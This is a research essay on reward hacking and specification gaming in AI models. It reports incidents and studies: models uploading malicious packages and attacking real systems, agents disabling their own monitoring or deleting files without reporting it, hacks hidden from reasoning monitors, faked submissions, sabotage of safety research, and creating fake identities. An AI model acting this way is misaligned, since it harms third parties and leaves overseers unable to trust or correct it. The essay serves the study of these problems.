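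The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic then showed separate copies of the model the result of each action without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system, while the model had clearly done so for only 1% of its actions during the incident. The model was evidently able to interpret the evidence, but interpreted it differently in the middle of the task.

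Stronger evidence that the internet was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Anthropic added such evidence and replayed the point at which the model was about to commit to the upload. The share of replays in which the model mentioned that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. When told outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package.

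Anthropic attributes this to biased reasoning and recklessness. The model interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and it kept pursuing its task even when doing so could cause harm. Its own recent activity seems to have contributed. A reminder to interact only with systems named in the task stopped it in 90% of replays when the reminder came last, but in only 40% when the model had taken three more turns since the reminder.

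Misreading fits the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.7 better than approval-seeking does. The model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it, partly because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised the systems were real, but it continued in most replays.

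Anthropic found no evidence in these incidents that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. In this respect they resembled Hacker-Opus. The researchers who trained Hacker-Opus tentatively suggest that gaming in training is a plausible risk factor for recent incidents of this kind. Anthropic could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning, which did not become more common during the training runs it examined. OpenAI was similarly unsure why two of its agents had weakened its safety monitoring. It suggested "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

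### Exploits that look like ordinary work

Models' stated reasons for gaming often sound innocent. Thaman found an explicit justification in 72% of exploits by models with visible reasoning, and the reasoning frequently presented the exploit as normal problem-solving. One model found a folder not mentioned in the task description and reasoned that checking it would be more efficient than scanning the raw logs. A person might make the same choice without thinking of it as cheating.

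Other justifications are harder to excuse. DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build and evaluate a machine-learning model. It read the checking script and inferred that the script never loaded the model. It then submitted an empty model file with invented performance figures, and described this as prioritising a valid submission given time constraints. DeepSeek-R1-Zero may not have thought this was wrong, but it deliberately submitted what the checker would accept instead of doing the work. An exploit can therefore seem legitimate to the model using it and still be aimed at the grader.

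### Inconsistent failures

Another argument for error starts from how erratic models are. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same tasks many times and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance is the scatter around that average. "Error-incoherence" is the share of the error that comes from variance. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake, and it approaches 1 if the mistakes have no consistent direction. Steady pursuit of a wrong goal should appear as bias.

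Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 series, and found that failures became more incoherent the longer the models reasoned or acted. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent than smaller ones on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest. The researchers expect failures by advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal.

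This has limited bearing on gaming, because the researchers believe their tasks had no meaningful reward misspecification. They worry that when a training objective is badly specified, the resulting bias would make up most of the remaining error as more capable models make fewer errors of other kinds. In effect, they consider reward hacking an exception to their argument and conclude that research on it has become relatively more important.

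The measure can also make deliberate gaming look incoherent if it happens only some of the time. Suppose a coding agent games in three of ten attempts and fails a hidden test each time, but works honestly and passes in the other seven. Its error is 0.3, of which 0.09 is bias² and 0.21 is variance. By this measure, its failures would be 70% incoherent, even if it was deliberately pursuing the visible score every time it failed.

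### Copying a colleague's shortcut

Agents that work in teams provide better evidence that gaming can arise without a settled pursuit of reward. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade writing code to get past that test, but an agent could either submit correct code that failed it or report the fault.

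Agents running gpt-5.6-luna broke the rule 7% of the time when they worked alone. In teams, they could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When agents saw a cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% of them cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents often cited the acceptance as their reason, as if it were permission.

Knowing how to cheat was not enough to produce this effect. When Vaid showed single agents a working cheat as an anonymous piece of code, the number who cheated rose only from 4 to 12 out of 60. Adding a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests had a larger effect, even without an example to copy. With that sentence, 30 of 68 single agents cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and no such sentence.

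A reward-seeker would also respond to news about what the grader accepts, so these results fit both explanations. Rejected cheats are a better test, because a model that cares only about its score has little reason to copy them. Yet most agents copied a cheat that the record labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer turned down nearly every cheat, and 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which no label showed whether a submission had passed. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, compared with 2% for the others. Imitation therefore seems to explain some of the gaming, possibly much of it.

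The behaviour also carried over to new work. Some agents saw an accepted cheat and then, in the same conversation, moved on to a second problem with an empty record. On that problem, 70% of them cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared (39% against 32%). The models' weights never changed, so the carryover was not a habit learned in training. It resembles the momentum in the Mythos 5 replays, where the model's own recent activity weakened the effect of a reminder.

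In one experiment, a warning from an honest colleague that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of cheats from 54 in 84 to 18 in 84. The agents' instructions already contained the rule, so many of them needed only a reminder that it applied. But a warning was much less effective once the record showed that a cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents still cheated.

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. It evidently understood the task, and Vaid suggests that differences in alignment training may partly explain why it behaved so differently from the other models.

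## Does gaming adapt to countermeasures or go away?

Training may explain why Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated after seeing an accepted cheat in Vaid's experiments, but the model could still game elsewhere. If gaming is adversarial, a model blocked from one route should switch to another that is still open. If gaming is an error, correcting the error should end it. If it is a habit, whether it continues should depend on what the model learns while the countermeasure is in place, and a badly chosen countermeasure could make the habit worse.

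All three views predict that gaming falls when a designer repairs a flawed test, so seeing it fall doesn't help us choose between them. Partial countermeasures, which act on only one sign of gaming or one route to it, are more informative.

### A penalty on visible reasoning

Google ran one such experiment by accident, described in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). In a small training run, not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent, but solution features that usually accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

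If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were about 126 by the end. Openly discussed hacks fell from about 89 to 80, while silent ones rose from about 11 to 46. Silent hacks rose by much more than open ones fell, so gaming as a whole seems to have increased. In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence.

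Selection can produce this apparently adversarial pattern even if the model doesn't know that anyone is reading its reasoning. Some hacks were silent from the beginning, and those escaped the penalty. The ratio of silent to open hacks rose about 4.5-fold over the run. If each update increased that ratio by 1%, it would take about 150 updates to produce this rise.

IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes other experiments in which selection started this way. Models came across some exploits by chance, such as ways to take advantage of grading their own work, were rewarded, and then used them more and more. When the flaw was a poorly chosen metric, training rewarded cheating from the start, so the models didn't need to discover an exploit by chance.

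Strategic concealment remains possible. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that an earlier Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was better than any current model at controlling its written reasoning. A model would need this ability to hide its plans deliberately, but having the ability is not evidence that a model uses it. A better test would be to tell a model about a monitor without training against that monitor. If the model's reasoning changed straight away, selection against that monitor could not be the cause. The late o3 checkpoint acted on beliefs about its grader that it had acquired from invented documents, so some models can probably adapt in this way.

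The designer should do the same thing in either case. A model's reasoning is useful for catching hacks only as long as training does not reward or penalize it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) cites the accident as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Someone who assumed the model was an adversary would have avoided the mistake, even if that assumption was wrong. A statistician might have avoided it too, because mentions of hacking are only a proxy for hacking, and heavy optimization tends to make proxies unreliable.

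### Telling a model not to cheat

A warning in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. If the model responds by gaming the specification in a different way, it is adapting without further training, using what it learned earlier.

Kouremetis (*Every Model Cheats*, 2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three prompts and audited all 1,518 attempts. Under the first prompt, which didn't warn against cheating, the models passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but only 26.1% legitimately. Some searched the internet for published solutions, and others read answer files in the test infrastructure. The second prompt told them to solve the task legitimately and not to search online for the answer. The third listed prohibited behaviours and warned that cheating would mean automatic failure.

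Cheating fell by about three quarters, from 33.0% to 8.5%, and what remained shifted from web searches towards probing the infrastructure. The adversary model predicts this shift, but most of the cheating stopped rather than switching to another method. Kouremetis also found four models that cheated more when warned. That finding is weak, because each model made only 23 attempts per prompt and a difference of one or two tasks could easily be chance.

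A threat of automatic failure lowers the score a model can expect from cheating, so a model optimizing only for its score would also have reason to obey. The drop therefore doesn't show that the models had simply misunderstood the rules. In the METR experiment that Rogero reproduced, where the prompts contained no threats, asking the model not to cheat made almost no difference.

A designer who warns a model against particular exploits can't name the ones nobody has thought of. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) tests the effect of such warnings by planting exploits in command-line tasks and varying how much the prompt reveals about them. A program can reliably identify when an agent uses one. An adversary should avoid the exploits named in the prompt and use the others, while a model that had misunderstood what people wanted should generalize from the warning and avoid both.

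### Permission to cheat

The best evidence for the habit view comes from changing what a model is told during training. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) taught a pretrained Anthropic model about reward-hacking methods, either through invented documents or in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on coding environments that Anthropic had used in production and that were vulnerable to those methods.

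The model learned to hack, and at about the same time it got worse on tests unrelated to coding scores. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. Hacker-Opus showed no sign of research sabotage, so hacking does not always spread to other behavior in the same way.

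The researchers then repeated the training with different instructions in the system prompt. One told the model not to hack. Another asked it to hack whenever it could, because this would help the researchers understand their environments. A milder one described the task as just getting the grading script to pass. The researchers removed these instructions before testing for misalignment.

The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that strict warnings against hacking led to far more misalignment, while encouraging hacking greatly reduced it. Framing hacking as acceptable cut final misalignment by 75% to 90%, even though the model hacked in more than 99% of attempts. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that Anthropic already uses this technique, called inoculation prompting, to train Claude.

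This result fits neither of the other views well. The model that was permitted to exploit its grader did so as thoroughly as any opponent could, but it did not go on to oppose its developers more generally. An account based only on errors in the score also fits poorly, because the environments had the same flaws under every prompt.

Ordinary safety training worked less completely. After training on chat-style prompts, the model behaved well in chat-style tests but remained misaligned when it worked as an agent. It may simply have learned good behaviour in chats, where the training took place. IBTimes UK describes it as having learned to behave when it sensed it was being observed, which is a more complicated explanation. More varied safety training helped, as did stopping the model from hacking in the first place.

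### Why permission might work

One explanation is that hacking with permission is a way of following instructions, so rewarding it doesn't teach the model disobedience that could spread to other situations.

Another explanation does not depend on moral meaning. *Inoculation Prompting: Eliciting Traits from LLMs During Training Can Suppress Them at Test-Time* (2025) suggests that an instruction makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising, so training changes the model less overall. In one experiment, a model was trained with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" on answers that were all in Spanish and in capital letters. When the instruction was removed after training, the model answered in English but still used capitals.

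A small calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose one number, the log-odds of hacking, determines how often a model hacks, and training continues until the model hacks 99% of the time.

| Instruction during training | Assumed starting rate | Distance training must move the log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| Strict warning | 1% | 9.2 |
| None | 5% | 7.5 |
| Permission | 90% | 2.4 |

If part of that movement carries over to situations without the instruction, a warning causes the most carryover and permission causes the least. The starting rates are invented and real networks have billions of parameters, but this order matches what MacDiarmid and colleagues found.

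*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) helps to separate the two explanations. It reproduces the main finding that misalignment rises as models learn to hack, but not in runs that never learn to. Inoculated models had misalignment scores very close to those of models that never hacked. The researchers then tried to get the same protection without a prompt, by training a model on synthetic documents that present reward hacking as compatible with being aligned. The trained model expressed this belief far more often than the original, even under adversarial questioning and in debate. It also judged its own hacks less harshly, but the belief did not protect it from becoming misaligned.

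If the meaning of hacking were all that mattered, this belief should have protected the model. The result fits the second explanation better, because a model can believe that hacking is acceptable without expecting to hack. But the belief may also have been too shallow to affect how the model learned, as the paper's title suggests.

### Does suspicion make a model cheat?

Treating a model as a cheater can help make it one, but MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment shows this only for training environments that rewarded ignoring warnings against cheating. In an environment without exploits, a model given the same warning would get no reward for disobeying it. The models Kouremetis tested, which were not being trained, mostly cheated less when warned.

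So the danger comes from forbidding a behaviour while still rewarding it. A designer who expects an adversary might add stern instructions to a flawed environment and feel safer. But the same designer could repair the environment first, which doesn't carry this risk.

Inoculation does not stop gaming in training, and may increase it, because the model now has permission. The developer still gets a model that has practised exploiting tests instead of writing good code. It is also unclear how much of the improvement is real. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) raises the possibility that behaviour learned under a fixed prompt becomes tied to that prompt and seems to vanish when the prompt changes. This can't fully explain MacDiarmid and colleagues' results, because the strict warnings were also fixed prompts that the researchers later removed, and the models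 trained with those warnings were worse.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) makes the related argument that common interventions can hide misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model may behave well in standard tests but badly when something in its context resembles the training that taught it to misbehave. The model need not intend to hide anything, since a context-dependent habit would produce the same behavior.

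### Training against the gaming itself

In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) try to reduce gaming itself as well as its side effects. They have the model write answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then train it as if it had written them under a prompt that permits misbehaviour. The answers contain less gaming, so training reinforces less of it, and the model learns to resist gaming even when a prompt permits it. The method reduced special-casing of code to pass faulty tests, lying to users, flattery, and prioritizing evaluation metrics over the quality of an answer.

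The grader was no better at the end than at the start. This counts against the view that gaming lasts until somebody repairs the specification, and supports the habit view of Turner, who co-wrote the paper.

Swapping prompts in the other direction can increase gaming. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner had a model solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged hacking. They discarded every solution that hacked and trained the model on the honest ones, with the prompt removed. The model then hacked more than before. It had focused heavily on the tests in its reasoning for the honest solutions, and training seems to have reinforced that reasoning.

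Labelling errors can't easily explain this, because the labels were correct. Training also didn't select for hacks, because the researchers had removed them all. The experiment is narrow, and a developer would have little reason to use a prompt that encourages hacking and then delete it. But it shows that correcting every visible outcome can leave the tendency to hack intact, or even strengthen it.

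### How far have rates fallen?

Some recent models game very little on independent tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by the AI security company Gray Swan, reports reward hacking results for 20 models. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

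Cheating rates vary widely across developers. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and between 16.6% and 44.1% for the four models with downloadable weights. Faisal describes one agent that was asked to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

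Comparisons between successive models suggest that developers can reduce cheating rates. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%), so the improvement is probably real. The Gemini 4 models all cheated in fewer than 20% of runs, far below the rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the difference may partly reflect size because Flash models are Google's smaller line.

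These results count against any claim that strong optimizers must game heavily, because the leading models are among the most capable in the world and had 25 scenarios with something to exploit. The results also fit the view that gaming is a habit that depends on training, since models of broadly similar ability game at such different rates.

### Correction or concealment

A low rate of gaming in tests has at least three possible explanations. Training may have removed the tendency to game, the model may recognise tests and behave well in them, or it may use exploits that the tests don't detect. Suppose a designer considers the first two equally likely, and both predict that the model will cheat in 1% of test runs. If the test finds that rate, they remain equally likely. The result rules out a model that cheats often and openly, but it doesn't help the designer choose between the remaining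 explanations.

In Google's accidental run, anyone who measured gaming by counting hacking-related terms in the model's reasoning would have reported a 61% improvement, even though the model was probably gaming more. Rogero concludes that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, which would also make undetected exploits more likely.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on the answers, even by accident. A model could still recognise that it is probably in a test. Efroni's planted exploits address a different weakness, the reliance on a person or another model to notice when an exploit is used. A program can detect this instead, but only for the exploits someone planted.

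OpenAI warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advises readers to consider its results together with the failures that remain, the limits of its monitoring, and evidence that the model can tell when it is being evaluated.

Some outsiders are more sceptical. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* notes that GPT-6 Astra came out less than two months after GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with METR's highest detected rate of cheating. If the two had similar training, OpenAI would have had to correct serious reward hacking quickly, with techniques that it had not used on Sol or that had failed there. This is a reason to ask what changed, but it is not evidence of concealment. The claim of similar training is an inference from the release dates, and the inoculation experiments show that one line in a training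 prompt can have a large effect.

Tests of other behaviour give more reason for doubt. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that the model carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did. For example, it created fake identities to deceive developers. The tests were fully simulated, and AISI had turned off the classifiers that would normally block such activity. Gray Swan's 0.8% belongs to the later GPT-6.2 Astra, so the two results don't contradict each other. They show that a newer model can be worse than its predecessors in one setting, whatever its record elsewhere. Opus 5.5 is a milder case, since it resisted the accepted cheats in Vaid's experiments but still cheated in some of Gray Swan's runs.

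To tell correction from concealment, researchers need measurements that would differ between the two. They could compare a model's behaviour in tests with its behaviour in real use, or suppress its internal representation of its grader, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5. A corrected model should behave much the same, while one that behaved well only for the grader should change.

The table compares the three views' predictions with the results, including some from earlier experiments on repairs and fresh labels. The predictions assume each view in its pure form, but many researchers hold a mixture.

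| Countermeasure | If gaming is adversarial | If it is an error | If it is a habit | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair known exploits | Moves to the remaining exploits | Falls as flaws disappear | Attempts continue even with nothing to find | Attacks without hints fell from 70% to 12% (Zeng and colleagues), but models searched for answers that Gui had removed |
| Label the policy's latest answers | New errors appear each round | Gap between proxy and true reward narrows | Persists in policies that have already learned it | Gap narrowed when policies restarted, but continued policies stayed bad (Wolf and colleagues) |
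| Penalize signs of gaming in reasoning | Signs vanish and gaming continues | Signs and gaming both fall | Silent gaming grows if it still earns reward | Hacking terms fell 61% and hack-like solutions rose 26% (Google) |
| Forbid gaming in the prompt | Moves to routes the prompt doesn't name | Falls if the model had misunderstood | Changes little unless training taught obedience to such warnings | Fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with some shift to other routes (Kouremetis), but hardly changed in METR's experiment |
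| Permit gaming during training | Gaming and wider misconduct both continue | No effect, since the flaws remain | Gaming continues but wider misconduct falls | Misalignment fell 75% to 90% while hacking stayed above 99% (MacDiarmid and colleagues) |
| Change the prompt between writing and training | Continues while the grader is exploitable | Continues until someone corrects the grader | Rises or falls with what training reinforces | Fell in one direction and rose in the other (Azarbal and colleagues) |

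## What it costs to assume the worst, and what it costs not to

No single view of gaming explains all of those results, so designers often have to choose a defence before they know what they are defending against. Planning for an adversary that never appears gives up true reward without any benefit, but treating real exploitation as noise may lose far more. The size of either loss depends partly on the rule the designer uses to choose a defence.

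### Three policies and three rules

Suppose the designers of a boat-racing agent have three policies to choose from and three hypotheses about what players want. The proxy, which counts points, may be right, players may care only about finishing, or they may strongly want to avoid crashes. The table gives invented true rewards for each policy under each hypothesis.

| Policy | Proxy is right | Only finishing counts | Crashes are costly | Worst case | Largest regret |
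|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Fast | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Looping for points | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 15 |

Maximin picks the cautious policy, which has the best worst case. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is how far it falls short of the best policy for that hypothesis, and minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. That is the fast policy, which has regrets of 2, 0 and 3.

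A designer who maximizes expected value also needs probabilities for the three hypotheses. If these are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the expected true reward is 8.8 for looping, 7.8 for fast and 5 for cautious. Maximin chooses cautious and gives up 3.8, while minimax regret chooses fast and gives up 1. If the probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, fast is best at 7.1 and the other two are worth 5 each, so trusting the proxy and assuming the worst both give up 2.1.

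A designer maximizing expected value would choose the cautious policy only if the probability of damaging crashes were above 40%, whereas one using maximin would choose it however unlikely those crashes were.

### Adjusting the level of caution

Engineers outside AI have long weighed how much performance to give up for caution. *The Price of Robustness* (Bertsimas and Sim, 2004) studies planners who accept slightly less than the best result for the expected data so that their plan still works if the data change.

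A common way to reduce the margin needed for worst-case protection is to assume a limit on how much can go wrong at once. Consider a van with 100 deliveries, each of which takes 10 minutes, or 12 if it goes badly. Full protection requires 200 spare minutes. But if each delivery has a one in ten chance of going badly, independently of the others, 40 spare minutes are enough on more than 999 days in 1,000. They are not enough if a snowstorm delays every delivery. Optimization can also make errors occur together, because a search for high scores favours policies on which many errors happen to be in the same direction.

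For reward models, *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a formula that runs from the average to the worst case:

effective reward = −b · log E[exp(−r/b)].

Here E averages over the designer's beliefs about the true reward r, and b is the strength of the KL penalty. If those beliefs follow a normal distribution, the formula subtracts the variance divided by 2b from the average. The next table applies it to the three policies, using the first set of probabilities.

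| b | Cautious | Fast | Looping for points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very large | 5.0 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 4.0 | −8.0 |
| Close to zero | 5.0 | 2.0 | −10.0 |

As b falls, the best policy changes from looping to fast to cautious, even though the beliefs stay the same. With this formula, the designer doesn't have to tune pessimism separately, but pessimism about the reward then depends on a penalty that the designer may have set for other reasons. In Liu and colleagues' method, the assumed correlation between proxy and true reward controls caution similarly.

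### Stopping before any plausible reward falls

In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured the downside of one cautious method. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, so every policy is a point in a region with flat sides, and a reward is a direction in which to move. Training first moves the policy straight towards higher proxy reward. When the policy reaches a side, it has to turn and move along it, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

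The designer chooses an angle θ, the largest difference in direction they consider possible between the proxy and the true reward. A step at an angle φ from the proxy's direction raises every plausible true reward as long as φ + θ is below 90 degrees. Training should therefore stop when the proxy gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its maximum. That threshold is 50% of the maximum when θ is 30 degrees and 87% when θ is 60 degrees.

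Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated worlds with randomly generated rewards. Without early stopping, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of experiments. Early stopping prevented all of these drops, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. About four in five experiments had no drop to prevent. These rates won't apply directly to real tasks, because their rewards aren't random. Still, the loss is large enough that Karwowski and colleagues recommend early stopping mainly where avoiding a drop is essential.

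The guarantee also depends on the angle θ. If the designer sets θ too low, the result can be as bad as ordinary training, whereas setting it too high only loses reward. A designer who is unsure therefore has reason to choose a large θ.

### Why too many worries recommend nothing new

In *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), a robot earns reward for reaching a target quickly and for favoring dirt over grass. Its designer forgot that lava might exist and tested the reward only on maps without it. A robot that takes this reward literally may drive into lava on a new map.

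Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot treat the reward as evidence about what the designer wants. Any reward that would have produced similar behaviour on the training maps fits that evidence equally well, including one that heavily penalizes lava. The robot samples plausible rewards and plans for the worst of them. On test maps where 5% of the squares were lava, it reliably avoided lava when its sensors identified the terrain. It did worse when it relied on a classifier trained only on dirt, grass and targets, which sometimes labelled lava as a target.

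However, this robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would avoid "a giant pot of gold" if it had never seen one. They found that the worst case depends on what the robot compares its plans with. If its starting position is worth zero under every plausible reward, it moves only when moving is better than staying under all of them. With enough uncertainty, it stays where it is.

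The boat's designers could end up in the same position. Suppose they can also leave the boat at the dock, which is worth 0 under every hypothesis, and someone suggests a fourth hypothesis under which all three racing policies are worth at most −1. If they follow maximin, they will then choose the dock, however far-fetched the new hypothesis is.

Some methods that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour assume the worst about actions missing from that record. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) explains that they in effect give every such action the lowest possible reward. A policy trained this way can combine recorded actions in new ways, but it has no reason to try an unrecorded one.

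### Minimax regret

A situation in which every option is equally bad adds no regret. If the fourth hypothesis makes all the racing policies worth −1, the dock still has a regret of 10 under the hypothesis that the proxy is right, while the fast policy's largest regret stays at 3. The designer who minimizes regret therefore keeps racing.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules in training. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns a goal that only coincided with the intended one in training, as when the CoinRun agent learns to head right instead of looking for the coin. In one environment, a mouse searches mazes for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner. An adversary chooses the training mazes, so it controls the situation but not the reward.

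With maximin training, the adversary selected mazes where the mouse scored badly. About 80% of the mazes in its collection had cheese that the mouse could not reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary corner mazes. The mouse rarely earned any reward to learn from and performed badly even on ordinary mazes. An adversary that maximizes regret gains no regret from impossible mazes, since no policy could do better on them. It selects mazes where the mouse runs to an empty corner although it could have reached the cheese.

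Theory also favours minimax regret here. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and training stops at a policy within ε of the best average reward. If mazes that separate the two goals make up at most a share ε of the training set, a mouse that always runs to the corner can count as nearly optimal. Minimax regret rules this out. Some policy does as well as possible in every maze, so the lowest achievable maximum regret is zero, and a policy within ε of that minimum falls short by at most ε in any mixture of mazes.

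With ordinary training on random mazes, the mouse reliably looked for the cheese only when about 10% of the mazes had it elsewhere, while 1% was enough for all the regret-based methods. These methods were less reliable in a harder environment with keys and chests, where one did worse than ordinary training because it had to estimate regret from the best result so far. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume the reward is right in the unusual mazes. In specification gaming the score is wrong, so an adversary that measures regret by that score could push the policy towards the exploit.

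Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, apply regret to the flawed score. Their opponent can change a reward model's scores for the answers to a prompt by a total of δ. Suppose two answers have scores of 1 and 0, and δ = 2. Maximin gives each answer half the time, because the opponent would lower the score of whichever answer was more common. Minimax regret gives the better-scoring answer 75% of the time, which hedges against error but still uses the scores. When δ rises to 10, that share falls to 55%, so minimax regret also comes close to ignoring the scores if the designer trusts them little enough.

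In language-model training, with a larger reward model standing in for the true reward, the regret method reached a peak of 1.43, compared with 1.27 for GRPO and 1.20 for PPO, two standard algorithms, and only 0.79 for the maximin version. Planning for the worst regret therefore did better here than using no such protection, but planning for the worst value did worse. Wang and colleagues' algorithm also adjusted its uncertainty during training, which may have contributed to the result.

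Minimax regret also has the drawback that adding a policy the designers would reject can change which of the other policies they choose. Suppose the boat's designers consider another policy, worth 0, 0 and 9 under the original three hypotheses. They would not choose it, because its largest regret is 10. But when crashes are costly, it raises the best possible reward from 5 to 9, so the fast policy's largest regret rises to 7 while the cautious policy's stays at 5. Under minimax regret, the designers would now choose the cautious policy instead of the fast one.

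### Who else pays

Caution also burdens people other than the designer. In the school admissions example from *Strategic Classification*, the cut-off that keeps out unqualified families makes a qualified family with 100 books spend 1.98 on more books to gain a place worth 2. A cut-off of 100 would spare such families that expense, but any family with at least one book could then buy enough to get in.

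*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines social burden as the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. It assumes that a person's cost rises with how much they must improve their apparent prospects. It proves that if a rule is more accurate under gaming than the rule that would be best without gaming, it also imposes a higher social burden. The most accurate rule under gaming imposes the highest burden of any rule an institution could sensibly choose.

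Guarding against gaming can burden some groups more than others. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If each extra point takes everyone the same effort, a lender that raises its cut-off to guard against gaming widens the gap in effort required of the two groups. Milli and colleagues recommend that institutions consider cut-offs between the two extremes. After a disaster, for instance, an aid organisation has to prevent false claims from using up its supplies, but the people who need help most may be least able to prove it. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* (2021) describes how to control this trade-off in training by adding a penalty for harmful social outcomes.

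In AI training, the equivalent harm falls on honest work and on the users who want it. The harm can be small, as when Zeng and colleagues' repeated repairs lowered honest success by only about two percentage points. But a defence that rejects legitimate solutions more often could teach a model to avoid good methods.

### When the worst case is worth planning for

Treating exploitation as benign error can also do harm. A developer who trusted the visible tests would have released Codex's lookup table as a working compiler, and one who ignored cheating could badly misjudge what GPT-5.6 Sol can do. Once hacking has led to wider misconduct, as in MacDiarmid and colleagues' experiment, better tests alone may not undo that misconduct.

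These failures are at least visible once somebody checks. The harm from too much caution is easier to miss, because nobody finds out how well a rejected policy would have performed.

Expected value can also recommend caution if the designer knows the odds. With the first set of probabilities, looping remains the best choice unless its value if crashes are costly falls below −60. Suppose the harm is permanent and that value is −100. If the probability that only finishing counts stays at 8%, looping is better than fast only if the probability of costly crashes is below about 1.2%. Few designers could defend an estimate that precise. Worst-case planning is more attractive here than for an advertising system with a fault that its owner can fix next week.

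Strong optimization makes the odds harder to estimate, because a designer usually learns about errors from ordinary behaviour. If a reward model greatly overrates one answer in 10,000, a user who sees a single answer probably won't notice, but a system that picks the top-scoring answer out of 10,000 will find such an answer about 63% of the time. Heavy-tailed errors make this worse, since a rare answer can have an enormous score.

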